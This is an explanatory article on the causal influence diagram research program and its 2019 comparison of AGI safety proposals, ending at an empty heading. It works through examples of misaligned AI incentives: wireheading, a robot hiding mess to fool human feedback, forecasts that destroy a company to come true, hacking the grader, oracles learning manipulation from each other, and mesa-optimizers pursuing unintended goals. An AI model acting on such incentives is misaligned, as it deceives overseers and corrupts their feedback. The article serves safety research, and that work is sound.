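# How the causal incentives program developed, and what it did for comparing AGI safety proposals

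## Causal influence diagrams and the safety proposals of 2018 and 2019

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a picture of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for variables and its arrows for the influence of one variable on another. Special shapes mark the variables that an agent chooses and the ones it tries to maximize.

Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind began using CIDs around 2019 to study the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Several groups had by then published proposals for building such systems safely, each in its own terms. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) redrew the main proposals as CIDs so that readers could compare them. The paper was among the first in a research program on incentives, meaning what an agent stands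 to gain by learning about or changing the things around it. The Causal Incentives Working Group, a collaboration of DeepMind and university researchers, has since continued the program.

### From a causal graph to a CID

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) give the example of a garden in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides. Rain affects whether the sprinkler runs, and rain and sprinkler both affect whether the grass is green. They define causation by intervention, so A causes B if changing A from outside would also change B. If the garden's owner waters only in dry weather, a running sprinkler is good evidence that it is not raining, but switching the sprinkler on by hand doesn't change the weather. The arrow therefore points from rain to sprinkler. An intervention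 on a node can change the nodes downstream of it but not those upstream.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph from the model. The graph gives only the structure. A model adds a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. For the garden, these are P(rain), P(sprinkler | rain) and P(green | rain, sprinkler), and their product is the probability of any combination of values of the three variables. Much of the program's appeal comes from this separation, because people can often guess the rough structure of a situation when nobody knows the probabilities.

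The garden model becomes a CID once an agent controls the sprinkler. The sprinkler becomes a decision node, usually drawn as a square, and the model no longer specifies its distribution because the agent chooses it. A utility node, usually drawn as a diamond, holds a number that the agent wants to be high, here perhaps a score for how green the grass is. The arrow from rain to sprinkler becomes an information link, drawn as a dotted line, which means the agent knows whether it is raining when it decides. Every other variable is a chance node. If a CID has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum.

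*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, introduces the notation with the program's standard small example, a one-step Markov decision process with four variables. Markov decision processes are the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| S1, the state at time 1 | chance | none |
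| A1, the agent's action | decision | S1 (information link) |
| S2, the state at time 2 | chance | S1 and A1 |
| R2, the reward | utility | S2 |

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones present. No arrow runs from A1 to S1, so the agent cannot change its starting state. None runs directly from A1 to R2, so the action earns reward only through the state it brings about. No arrow runs from S2 to A1, since the agent has to act before S2 exists.

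For longer tasks the pattern repeats, with S2 leading to A2 and S3, and so on. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues then vary the information links to fit what the agent knows. If the agent knows the rules of its environment, it needs only the current state, so each action has a single information link. If it does not know how states change or which states earn reward, the diagram includes separate nodes for the unknown parts. Past states and rewards are then linked to each later action because they are evidence about those parts. If the agent sees only some of the state, for instance through a camera, the links come from its observations and past rewards instead.

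### Policies, and what it takes to call a system an agent

A policy is a rule for deciding. For each decision node it gives the probability of every option, given the values at the other end of the information links. In the one-step example it is a distribution π(a1 | s1). Once the agent has a policy, the CID becomes an ordinary causal model, with the joint distribution

P(s1) · π(a1 | s1) · P(s2 | s1, a1) · P(r2 | s2).

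The value of a policy is its expected utility, V^π = E[ΣU | π], and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. There may be more than one optimal policy.

Suppose a heating controller runs in a room that is cold on 70 percent of mornings and warm on the rest. The room ends up comfortable only if the controller heats it when it is cold or leaves the heater off when it is warm. The reward is 1 if the room ends up comfortable and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is to heat only when the room is cold, which has a value of 1. Removing the information link from S1 to A1 leaves the physics of the room unchanged, but the policy can no longer depend on whether the room is cold. The best policy is then to heat every morning, and the value falls to 0.7.

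It is less obvious that a trained neural network has a utility at all. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They treat a system as an agent pursuing a goal if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the diamond in the diagram. They call the utility "a kind of fiction". This is clearest when all learning happens before deployment. The developers then freeze the policy and the system receives no further reward, but the diagram still represents it as acting for the reward it had in training. This is an assumption about what training produces, and the diagram provides no way to test it.

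The diagrams also assume that the agent "knows" the set-up it faces, either because its designers built the algorithm for that set-up or because earlier training prepared it. The agent is perfectly rational, too. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede that this is almost always unrealistic, but argue that rational behaviour is the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. The agent judges its options by what they would cause, as causal decision theory prescribes, and so ignores what its choice might reveal about earlier events. The person drawing the diagram must already know the causal structure. These assumptions leave out mistakes due to limited reasoning and inputs that an attacker has crafted to fool an imperfect system. They are also awkward for a system that starts out agent-like and stops being so after a breakdown or a change to its own code.

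### Where the notation came from

CIDs descend from influence diagrams, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised for decision analysis. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of the information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The region presented too many combinations of events for a decision tree, which needs a separate branch for each combination, whereas an influence diagram needs only one node per variable. The diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other. Horvitz (2005) recounts in *From the Guest Editor* that the founding manuscript circulated as a technical report in 1981 and reached a journal only in 2005.

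Influence diagrams describe a single decision-maker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended them to several, each with its own decision and utility nodes. In the paper's example, Alice considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree to get a view of the ocean. Bob cannot tell whether she has done it, but he can see that the tree is sick and may call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree to choose well, but Bob does not need to know Alice's policy, because he can see the tree's condition and nothing else about her decision matters for his choice. With several agents, the solution is a Nash equilibrium instead of an optimal policy, meaning a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

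Koller and Milch wanted to compute such equilibria quickly. If landowners build one after another along a new road, the size of Koller and Milch's diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the equivalent game tree grows exponentially. The safety researchers had little use for this speed, but they needed a notation that could represent more than one agent, because some of the proposals involve two competing systems or a large number of systems.

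Neither kind of diagram had to be causal. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of model. The lowest supports predictions from correlations, the next supports claims about the effects of interventions, and the highest supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had something been different. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) place Koller and Milch's diagrams on the lowest level. Decision analysts study the effects of actions, but for years they avoided the word "cause". In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman write that the word had been "taboo" in their field and credit Pearl with helping to change that.

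The same two researchers, Heckerman and Shachter, had joined the traditions early. Their 1994 conference paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, introduced the term "causal influence diagram" and used a coin toss to show that an ordinary influence diagram can miss a causal effect. Someone bets heads or tails on a fair coin. If the diagram includes only the bet and the result, it needs no arrow between them, because the chance of winning is one half either way. Yet on any given toss, the bet determines whether the person wins. An ordinary diagram can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist. In the paper's example of smoking and diet, leaving out a gene that affects both lung cancer and the heart forces extra arrows into the diagram, so smoking seems to affect the heart even though the example assumes it does not.

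An adviser who only wants the best bet doesn't need the missing arrow, since both bets are equally good, but a study of incentives does need it, because it has to find out what the bettor can influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes its use of the diagrams as an inversion of the traditional one, because it uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do when its training optimises a given objective, rather than to help a person decide. An agent can pursue a variable as a means to reward only if its actions change that variable and the variable in turn changes the reward, and correlation doesn't guarantee either effect.

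The DeepMind papers therefore set stricter requirements for a diagram than Heckerman and Shachter did. The 1994 definition concerns the effects of decisions. Once the values of a variable's parents are settled, no decision may affect it further. The later papers require all arrows to be causal, including those between variables that no decision affects. As a working test, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues say that a directed path should lead from X to Y exactly when an outside intervention on X could affect Y.

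### The proposals, and why they were hard to compare

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use "framework" to mean a way of building or training an AI system, or of placing it in an environment, described at a higher level than particular algorithms. A safety framework is meant to expose or solve a safety problem. Six of the frameworks they drew recur throughout the program.

In two of the proposals, an agent learns what a person wants while it acts in the world. Jan Leike and colleagues set out reward modeling in 2018. In this approach, people give feedback on the agent's behaviour, for instance by stating preferences or demonstrating the task, and a learned model turns the feedback into rewards that the agent pursues. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, a human and a machine act in the same environment for the same rewards,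 but only the human knows what the rewards are, so the machine has to infer them from the human's actions.

Another three proposals concern systems that answer questions. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle of 2017 is meant to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a trusted forecast of a company's collapse that causes the collapse. After each query, a biased coin decides whether people read the answer. If they do, the system's reward is zero; otherwise, a machine later grades the answer against what happened. Debate, from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, is for questions whose answers people cannot easily check, such as which climate policy will look best in a hundred years. Two systems argue for rival answers, and the one that convinces a human judge gets the reward. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), from Paul Christiano and colleagues in the same year, breaks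 a hard question into easier ones for weaker systems to answer. A person combines the answers, a stronger system learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the stronger system as the helper.

Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS), from 2019, differs somewhat from the other proposals. Drexler expected very capable AI to take the form of many separate services, each with limited resources and a short-term objective, and argued that the main safety concern is large collections of these services rather than any single agent.

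These proposals were hard to compare because they were described in such different terms. CIRL is a game in which one player lacks information, IDA is a training schedule, and the counterfactual oracle is essentially a rule about who may read what. Even similar proposals were hard to tell apart. Reward modeling and CIRL both have a machine learn a person's preferences, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues open their paper by asking what the key differences between the two are. Reward modeling is described in terms of feedback data and CIRL in terms of human actions, and it is not immediately clear whether these play the same role.

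The assumptions that mattered most for safety were often left unstated. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, but in practice a physical device computes the reward, and a capable agent might tamper with that device. Supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, assumes that the system's output doesn't affect the right answer, which is false for a stock forecast that traders act on. Researchers studied such problems, but Everitt, Ortega and colleagues observe that this work often relied on philosophical argument or on a mathematical model made for one kind of incentive, so there was no obvious way to apply a result from one proposal to another.

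For every proposal, a CID must specify what the agent decides, what it maximises, what it knows when it decides, and what causes what. The modeller must still judge which variables to merge, split or leave out. Reward modeling and IDA can both use earlier AI systems to help train later ones. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues treated these helpers as part of the training process, because they found that drawing them as separate agents complicated the diagrams without adding much insight. CAIS fits least well, because each of its services can be regarded as an agent but the collection as a whole cannot.

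## The 2019 comparison of safety frameworks

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues published their comparison in June 2019. It consists of thirteen diagrams, each with a few paragraphs of explanation. It has no experiments or theorems and doesn't rank the proposals by safety. The researchers wanted to give an accessible, visual introduction to the main frameworks and show each one's assumptions. They worked above the level of particular algorithms because they thought the details of training could hide patterns of behaviour that any capable agent in the same framework would show.

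### Thirteen diagrams in two groups

Seven of the diagrams build on the Markov decision process. Three of these cover ordinary reinforcement learning and differ in what the agent knows. In the fourth, the agent can alter its own reward function. The fifth shows a remedy called current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now. The last two cover reward modeling and CIRL.

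The other six diagrams concern systems that answer questions, such as a program that forecasts share prices for a trader or suggests diagnoses to a doctor. They cover supervised learning, self-fulfilling prophecies, the counterfactual oracle, debate, IDA and comprehensive AI services. The authors see some safety advantages in these systems, which do not act on the world directly or plan far ahead. But an answer can change the world when somebody acts on it, and several of the diagrams deal with such effects.

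Seven of the thirteen diagrams depict proposals for making AI safer. Four depict ordinary machine learning, and two depict problems: an agent that can alter its reward function, and a forecaster whose forecasts come true because people believe them. This mixture is useful because most of the diagrams differ from a simpler, related one by only a few nodes or arrows, so a reader can compare a problem with its proposed remedy and see which arrow was removed.

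### Reward modeling and CIRL

Suppose a household robot has to learn how a person wants the kitchen tidied. The reward modeling and CIRL diagrams both represent the person's preferences as a variable Θ^H, which the robot cannot observe.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues write reward modeling, in which the rewards come from a model trained on the person's feedback, as two equations:

D_i = G(S_1, A_1, …, S_i, A_i; Θ^H)

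R_i = M(S_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1})

Here S_i is the state of the kitchen at step i, A_i is the robot's action, D_i is the feedback and R_i is the reward. G is the process that produces the feedback, and M is the reward model. The equations give each piece of feedback arrows from the person's preferences, Θ^H, and from everything the robot has done so far. They give each reward arrows from the current state and from all earlier feedback. There is no arrow from Θ^H to R_i, so the person's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback.

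In CIRL, the person works in the kitchen alongside the robot. An arrow runs from the person's preferences, Θ^H, to their actions, because the person knows what they want and acts on it. Another runs from each of those actions to the next state, because putting a cup away, for example, changes the kitchen. The robot watches what the person does, so information links run from the person's actions to the robot's decisions. An arrow also runs directly from Θ^H to every reward, because the reward depends on how well the state satisfies the person's true preferences.

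| | Reward modeling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the person provides | feedback on the robot's behaviour | actions in the shared environment |
| What this directly affects | later rewards | the next state |
| How preferences reach the reward | through the feedback | directly |
| Whether the robot sees its rewards | yes | no |

The two proposals look nearly the same if one reads the person's actions in CIRL as a kind of feedback. The paper acknowledges the resemblance but uses the arrows to distinguish them, treating the path from preferences to reward as the key difference. It also notes that a CIRL agent may still not know how much reward it has earned when the task is over, because it never sees the rewards. The person doesn't need to see them either, because someone who knows the preferences can work out the rewards.

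The paper does not go further than this, but the difference affects whether the robot can gain by hiding a mess. Suppose the robot pushes the dirty pans into a cupboard where the person never looks. In reward modeling, the person sees a clear worktop and approves, and the model learns to reward clear worktops. The robot's action affects the feedback, which affects later rewards, so the robot can gain by making the kitchen look tidy. In the CIRL diagram, the hidden pans count against the robot even if the person never finds them, because the reward depends on the real state of the kitchen and the person's real preferences. Fooling the person helps the robot only if it leads the person to do something that improves the kitchen.

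CIRL is not necessarily safer in practice. Engineers train reward models because nobody can calculate a reward directly from a person's preferences. The direct arrow in CIRL specifies what the robot ought to maximise, but not how to build a robot that does so. A CIRL robot has to infer the preferences from the person's behaviour, and it will infer the wrong ones if it misunderstands how people choose their actions. The longer path in reward modeling describes a system that engineers can build, and includes the step where it can go wrong.

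### Forecasts that make themselves true

The supervised learning diagram is one of the simplest in the paper. The system answers a question, and its reward depends on the answer and on a state of the world, here the correct label. No arrow runs from the answer to the state, which means that the answer does not affect the state. This assumption holds for image recognition if people labelled the pictures independently of the system. It also holds for theorem proving, because a proof checker's result does not depend on whether anyone believes the proof.

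When the system forecasts share prices, however, investors may act on the forecast before the price used to judge it is set, so the diagram needs an arrow from the answer to the world state. That arrow completes a path from the answer, through the world state, to the reward, so the system can earn reward either by predicting the world well or by changing the world to fit its prediction.

Suppose a company's shares will be worth either 100 or 0 in a week, and the system gets a reward of 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. If nobody publishes a forecast, the company has an 80 percent chance of surviving. Investors trust the system so much that a forecast of 0 would give the company a 99 percent chance of failing, while a forecast of 100 would leave its chances unchanged. The expected rewards depend on which diagram applies.

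| Set-up | Expected reward for forecasting 100 | Expected reward for forecasting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast cannot affect the price | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The forecast affects the price | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the middle row, the best policy is to forecast zero and let the forecast destroy the company. The system gets full marks because the forecast was accurate, and it needs no ill will towards the company to do this.

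The counterfactual oracle restores the original figures by grading the answer against a world in which nobody reads it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw this as a twin network, a type of diagram that shows two copies of the world. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced these diagrams in 1994. In the actual copy, people read the answer and it affects the state. In the counterfactual copy, nobody reads the answer, so no arrow runs from it to the state. The reward has an arrow from the counterfactual state but none from the actual state.

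Supervised learning and the counterfactual oracle therefore break the path in different places. In supervised learning, the answer does not affect the state used to grade the system. With the oracle, the answer still affects the actual world, but the actual world no longer affects the reward. A trader who reads "100" may still buy shares and push up the price, but the system has no incentive to choose its answer in order to cause such effects.

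Each solution has a drawback. Supervised learning needs questions whose correct answers do not depend on the system. If developers train a system on such questions and then use it where its answers do influence events, the authors expect it to keep acting as if they did not. The counterfactual oracle can handle questions about events that its answers would influence, but it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If it predicts a terrible flu season and the public responds by getting vaccinated, the prediction will turn out to be wrong, even though it was useful.

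Once people have read an answer, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not, so in practice the oracle relies on the coin in Stuart Armstrong's design, which decides whether an answer is read. If an answer goes unread with probability ε, and the oracle earns reward only when that happens, its expected reward is ε times its expected score in the unread cases. With ε at 0.01, the two share forecasts have expected rewards of 0.008 and 0.002. Their ranking is the same as before, so the best answer does not change. But only one answer in a hundred is graded, so the oracle has little to learn from.

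The design does not require a reward. A month before the framework paper, Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, addressed Paul Christiano's question of whether a simple sequence predictor could replace the reward-maximising system. Armstrong concluded that it could, and that it would keep the counterfactual property. This supports the comparison's emphasis on causal structure, since the protection depends on where the training data comes from.

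Neither solution helps with questions whose answers nobody can check in time. The debate and IDA diagrams are for such questions. In the debate diagram, the human judgment alone determines both systems' rewards, so training doesn't have to wait for events, but the winning answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. The IDA diagram resembles the one for supervised learning, except that the person's combined answer replaces the correct label. In the diagram for comprehensive AI services, one service's output can be another's input.

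### What the modeller decides

The authors discuss the limits of their method. They defend the intentional stance by arguing that it can already be applied to current systems and will probably suit more advanced ones better. The assumption that the agent is rational is harder to defend when a system is attacked. If an attacker changes a few pixels in a photograph and an image classifier mistakes a cat for a lorry, the supervised learning diagram stays the same, because the failure comes from the classifier's limited ability and not from its incentives.

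Another limit is that modellers can choose how to split and merge variables. An accurate diagram must show the correct causal paths and must not imply that two variables are independent when they are not, but many diagrams of the same system can meet both conditions. The paper's example is the reward function. The physical device that computes the reward is part of the world, so a modeller can leave it inside the basic diagram's single node for the state of the world or give it a node of its own.

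If the device stays inside the state node, the diagram shows an agent that earns reward by changing the state, which is what any agent is supposed to do. Giving the device its own node adds a path from the agent's action to the reward function and then to the reward. This path shows that the agent might collect reward by altering the function, which researchers call wireheading. Both diagrams are accurate, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between them as a trade-off between detail and the big picture. In this case, though, omitting the detail hides the safety problem. A diagram without a dangerous path is therefore reassuring only if the modeller has given the relevant variables their own nodes.

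Modellers can also leave some variables out. The reward modeling diagram has no node for the reward model, because the arrows from feedback to reward already represent its effect. But the diagram must include the person's preferences, even though nobody can observe them, because they are a common cause of the feedback on different days. A person who dislikes clutter on Monday will probably dislike it on Tuesday, so the two days' feedback will tend to agree even though Monday's did not cause Tuesday's. Without the preferences, the diagram could not explain this agreement.

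### Objections on the Alignment Forum

The authors posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. They asked readers whether the diagrams represented the frameworks accurately, whether the notation helped, and which other frameworks they should model. Readers praised the layout and diagrams. One reader, who had written about Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people or machines optimise it), thought the approach could explicitly address one class of such failures. Other comments were more critical.

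One reader doubted that the arrows carry enough information. The reader argued that every box stands for a complicated function, and that the contents of the boxes usually reveal far more about an AI system than the connections between them do. The reader had tried to draw value-learning proposals as hierarchical diagrams of information flow, which worked for a few standard cases but was more trouble than it was worth for the rest. The reader suggested that perhaps people should just use the text if they have to consult it carefully to understand a diagram.

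The authors replied that they did not think people should use only CIDs, but they argued for CIDs over information-flow diagrams. One of them had also explored information-flow diagrams and found them surprisingly hard to make precise, since their arrows seemed to lack the formal meaning that arrows have in a causal graph. For hierarchical cases, they pointed to existing work on networks of influence diagrams. The critic called these good points, but suggested that the paper was using CIDs mainly to communicate and almost as metaphors.

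The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Arrows are enough to show that a trusted forecaster can gain from making a self-fulfilling prophecy. They help little in judging debate, because whether debate works depends on whether true arguments tend to persuade human judges better than false ones. The diagram has an arrow from the debaters' statements to the judgment in either case, and the arrow doesn't specify how the judgment depends on those statements.

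The same reader complained that CIRL and IDA divide their systems up so differently that their diagrams aren't really comparable. The authors agreed that modellers choose how much to pack into each node, and said they had split and combined nodes several times in most of their diagrams. They attributed the mismatch to the proposals themselves, since CIRL roughly has the machine somehow infer human preferences from human actions, while IDA gives a fairly detailed recipe for supervised learning. They added that people notice this difference when they try to draw the diagrams.

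That is a reasonable defence of the drawings, but if one diagram depicts a goal and another a procedure, a reader cannot tell from the arrows which proposal would work better. Reward modeling and CIRL differ in a similar way. CIRL's direct arrow from preferences to reward mostly reflects how little the proposal specifies, though it may look like an advantage.

Another reader rejected the claim that counterfactual oracles fix the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because the claim assumes that the automatic grader resists manipulation and correctly measures the quantity people care about. The authors agreed that their argument is valid only under those assumptions.

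The diagram makes the assumptions easy to miss. The reward node has arrows from the answer and from the world in which nobody reads it, so a reader will assume that the reward comes from a fair comparison of the two. But a real grader is a computer program that takes the answer as input. If the oracle could find an answer that corrupts the program, it could get full reward without being accurate. The existing arrow from answer to reward already covers this possibility, so a modeller would have to give the grader its own node to make it visible, much as the reward function needed one earlier.

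The worry about the grader also came up in the discussion of another forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. A commenter pointed out that a physical system produces the grade, so the grade is not causally independent of the oracle's predictions. The commenter thought that making the grader very hard to hack would bring back the old problem of keeping a dangerous system in a box, because the developers would still be running a system that searches for ways to hurt them.

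A different problem arises if several organisations use counterfactual oracles for the same forecast. Each organisation tosses its own coin, so when one oracle's answer goes unread, people may still be reading the others. The unread oracle's grade then depends on a world that other forecasts have influenced. Another forum participant worried that the oracles could learn from one another in this way and end up making manipulative predictions. A multi-agent diagram could represent this problem, but one with a single oracle cannot.

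Causal diagrams also leave out the possibility that an oracle considers more than what its answers cause. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a later forum post, distinguishes causal oracles from acausal ones, which also consider what their predictions reveal about the world. An oracle that ignores both would be ideal for safety, according to the post, but is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody knew how to make it more likely through training. Counterfactual oracles can still be much safer, according to the post, than oracles graded on what actually happens. The counterfactual oracle therefore improves on naive forecasting, but it is not the complete fix that the missing arrow suggests.

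### Training objectives and learned goals

The reader who questioned the oracles also questioned the claim by Everitt, Kumar and colleagues that an agent with a frozen policy still acts for its training reward. The reader said this usually isn't true, because the objective an observer would infer from a trained agent's behaviour often differs from the one used in training. The authors called this a fair point and said they should probably weaken the claim somewhat.

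The concession is significant because the claim connects the diagrams to real systems. A CID of a training set-up has the training reward in its utility node. If the trained agent pursues something else, the diagram may not describe that agent's incentives.

The reader credited the point to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a series that Evan Hubinger (username evhub) had just posted on the same forum, on 31 May. The series was based on a paper he wrote with four co-authors. That paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), is dated 11 June and distinguishes what a system was optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything.

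Their argument begins with the training algorithm, which they call the base optimizer. It searches through possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well on a base objective, such as the expected reward in reinforcement learning. The network it finds may itself be an optimizer, one that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the training algorithm found that produced good performance in training. Once training is over, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective, so any difference between the two objectives can start to matter.

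Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. Its training reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that wants to reach doors therefore earns the same rewards in training as one that wants to reach red things. The developers then put the agent in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors. If it learned to seek red things, it navigates to a red object as skilfully as it would have navigated to the door if it had learned to seek doors. This failure, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, is now known as goal misgeneralisation.

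A CID can represent either agent. In one diagram, the arrow into the utility node comes from whether the agent reached a door, and in the other it comes from whether the agent reached something red. Each diagram correctly describes an agent that training might produce, and the developers cannot tell from the scores in the training mazes which one they have. They would have to test the agent in mazes where the doors are not red and other objects are, or find out how the network works inside.

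The paper also helps to show that the problem with the intentional stance is the assumption that a system's behavioural objective must be its training reward. The behavioural objective is the goal that an observer would recover from the system's behaviour using a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a system's actions. Someone who takes the intentional stance needs only an objective of this kind, whatever happens inside the machine. The red-seeking agent has one, and an observer could use it to predict what the agent will do.

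A behavioural objective can fail to predict anything new about a system. For example, one could say that a bottle cap's goal is to behave exactly like a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but only because a person designed it to, and it does no searching of its own. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. The framework paper deliberately leaves internal structure out, so its method cannot by itself distinguish a system with a goal that will carry over to new situations from one with a collection of habits.

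This distinction leads to two alignment problems. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the trained system's own objective to the training objective. The difference between reward modeling and CIRL concerns outer alignment because it is about how human preferences reach the reward. None of the thirteen diagrams has a separate node for the objective that a system acquires in training. A proposal could therefore have ideal arrows in its diagram and still produce a system that pursues the wrong goal.

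Two of the framework paper's four authors, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, already knew of a closely related problem. They had co-written the 2018 paper that set out reward modeling, which described a "reward-result gap" between the learned reward model and the reward function one would recover from the agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues credit that paper and treat misaligned mesa-optimizers as a special case of the gap.

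The evidence in 2019 was weaker than the forum comment implied. The comment said that trained agents usually do not optimise their training reward, but Hubinger and colleagues argued mainly that they might not. Besides the imagined mazes, they offered an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes choose not to have children. They warned that the analogy would not hold up under close scrutiny. They also wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood, and that image classifiers generally do not perform optimisation. But the mere possibility that an agent might not optimise its training reward undermined the general claim in the framework paper, which offered no argument that training would produce the intended goal.

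Researchers still consider the gap between a developer's intent and a model's learned objective a problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes the gap to misspecification and estimation error, and argues from it for limiting how hard general-purpose AI models optimise. A CID can help with misspecification, since it can show feedback as a step between a person's preferences and the reward. It cannot represent estimation error, because it assumes that the agent already maximises its utility perfectly.

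## Incentives defined and read from a graph

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues had read their diagrams informally, taking a path from a forecast to a reward as a sign that the forecaster might exploit that path. They did not define an incentive exactly or show whether such a path proves that one exists. Three other papers did both for agents that make a single decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, first version February 2019) defined two kinds of incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) added two more. *Agent Incentives*, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues wrote for the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), brought the four together and settled on the names that the program still uses.

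### What an agent would like to know

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use a fitness tracker as their running example. A machine learning system recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its utility is how fit the person becomes. The best recommendation depends on how active the person is, which the system cannot observe. It receives a step count, which depends on activity and the tracker's firmware, and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone.

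In the terms of 2019, an agent has an observation incentive for a variable X if seeing X before making its decision D would raise the utility it can expect. A modeller finds the value V* of the best policy with and without an information link from X to D, and checks whether

V*(with X → D) > V*(without X → D).

The difference is the value of information, which Ronald Howard introduced into decision analysis in 1966. The heating controller described earlier scores 1 if it can detect whether the room is cold and 0.7 if it cannot, so this information is worth 0.3. The definition applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because an arrow from an effect of the decision back to the decision would create a loop.

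The arrows alone often show that a variable has no value of information. The test uses d-separation, a standard rule for whether one variable can carry information about another, given what an observer already knows. Information can travel along a path with or against the arrows. It passes through the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) unless the observer already knows B. It passes through a collider (A → B ← C) only if the observer knows B or one of its effects. Two variables are d-connected if information can pass along at least one path between them, and d-separated otherwise.

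The step count is useful to the fitness system because activity affects both the count and the person's fitness, and the system has no direct measure of activity. The distance estimate adds nothing because it is connected to activity only through the step count, which the system already has. The step count is also a collider, since both the person's activity and the firmware affect it. The firmware alone reveals nothing about the person, but information about whether it misses steps would help the system interpret a low step count.

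In a diagram with one decision, X can have value of information exactly when it is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. An observation that fails this test is "nonrequisite", meaning that the agent can ignore it and still act optimally. Deleting the information links from all such observations gives a smaller graph, the minimal reduction, which is used in two of the other tests. In the fitness example, the minimal reduction has no link from the distance estimate to the recommendation.

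### What an agent would like to control

The other concept from 2019 was the intervention incentive, now called value of control. An agent has an intervention incentive for a variable X if it could expect more utility by choosing how X depends on its causes, in addition to making its usual decision. The graph permits such an incentive exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to a utility node.

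The fitness system would benefit from making the person more active, since activity improves fitness. It would also benefit from better firmware, because a more accurate step count allows a better recommendation. Improving the distance estimate would not help. In the original graph, a path runs from the estimate through the recommendation to fitness, but the minimal reduction removes the path's first arrow.

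Information about something can be useful even when control over it isn't, and vice versa. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, but dirtying somebody's clothes doesn't make them fitter. If the system already has complete information about a tracker's firmware, learning about the firmware's designer doesn't help it, although a better designer would have produced a better tracker.

### What a path proves

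Both tests are sound and complete. The doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines these terms. A test is sound if any incentive it rules out for a graph is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if any incentive it does not rule out is present in at least one model with that graph. A complete test cannot be improved without information beyond the graph's arrows.

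If the graph is correct, a missing path therefore rules out an incentive, but a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. In the heating example, a path runs from the morning temperature to the room's comfort, so the graph permits value of control over the temperature. But a controller that can see the temperature already gets the maximum score of 1, so control would add nothing. If the controller couldn't see the temperature, control would be worth 0.3, because it could make every morning cold, always heat, and always be right. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

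Other researchers had proved the information test sound around 2000. Completeness was harder to prove, because a variable can be d-connected to the utility, and statistically related to it, without changing how much utility the agent can obtain. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved completeness by constructing, for any graph that passes the test, a model in which the agent does worse without the observation. Two other groups independently proved the same result in 2020.

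### Incentives that shape behaviour

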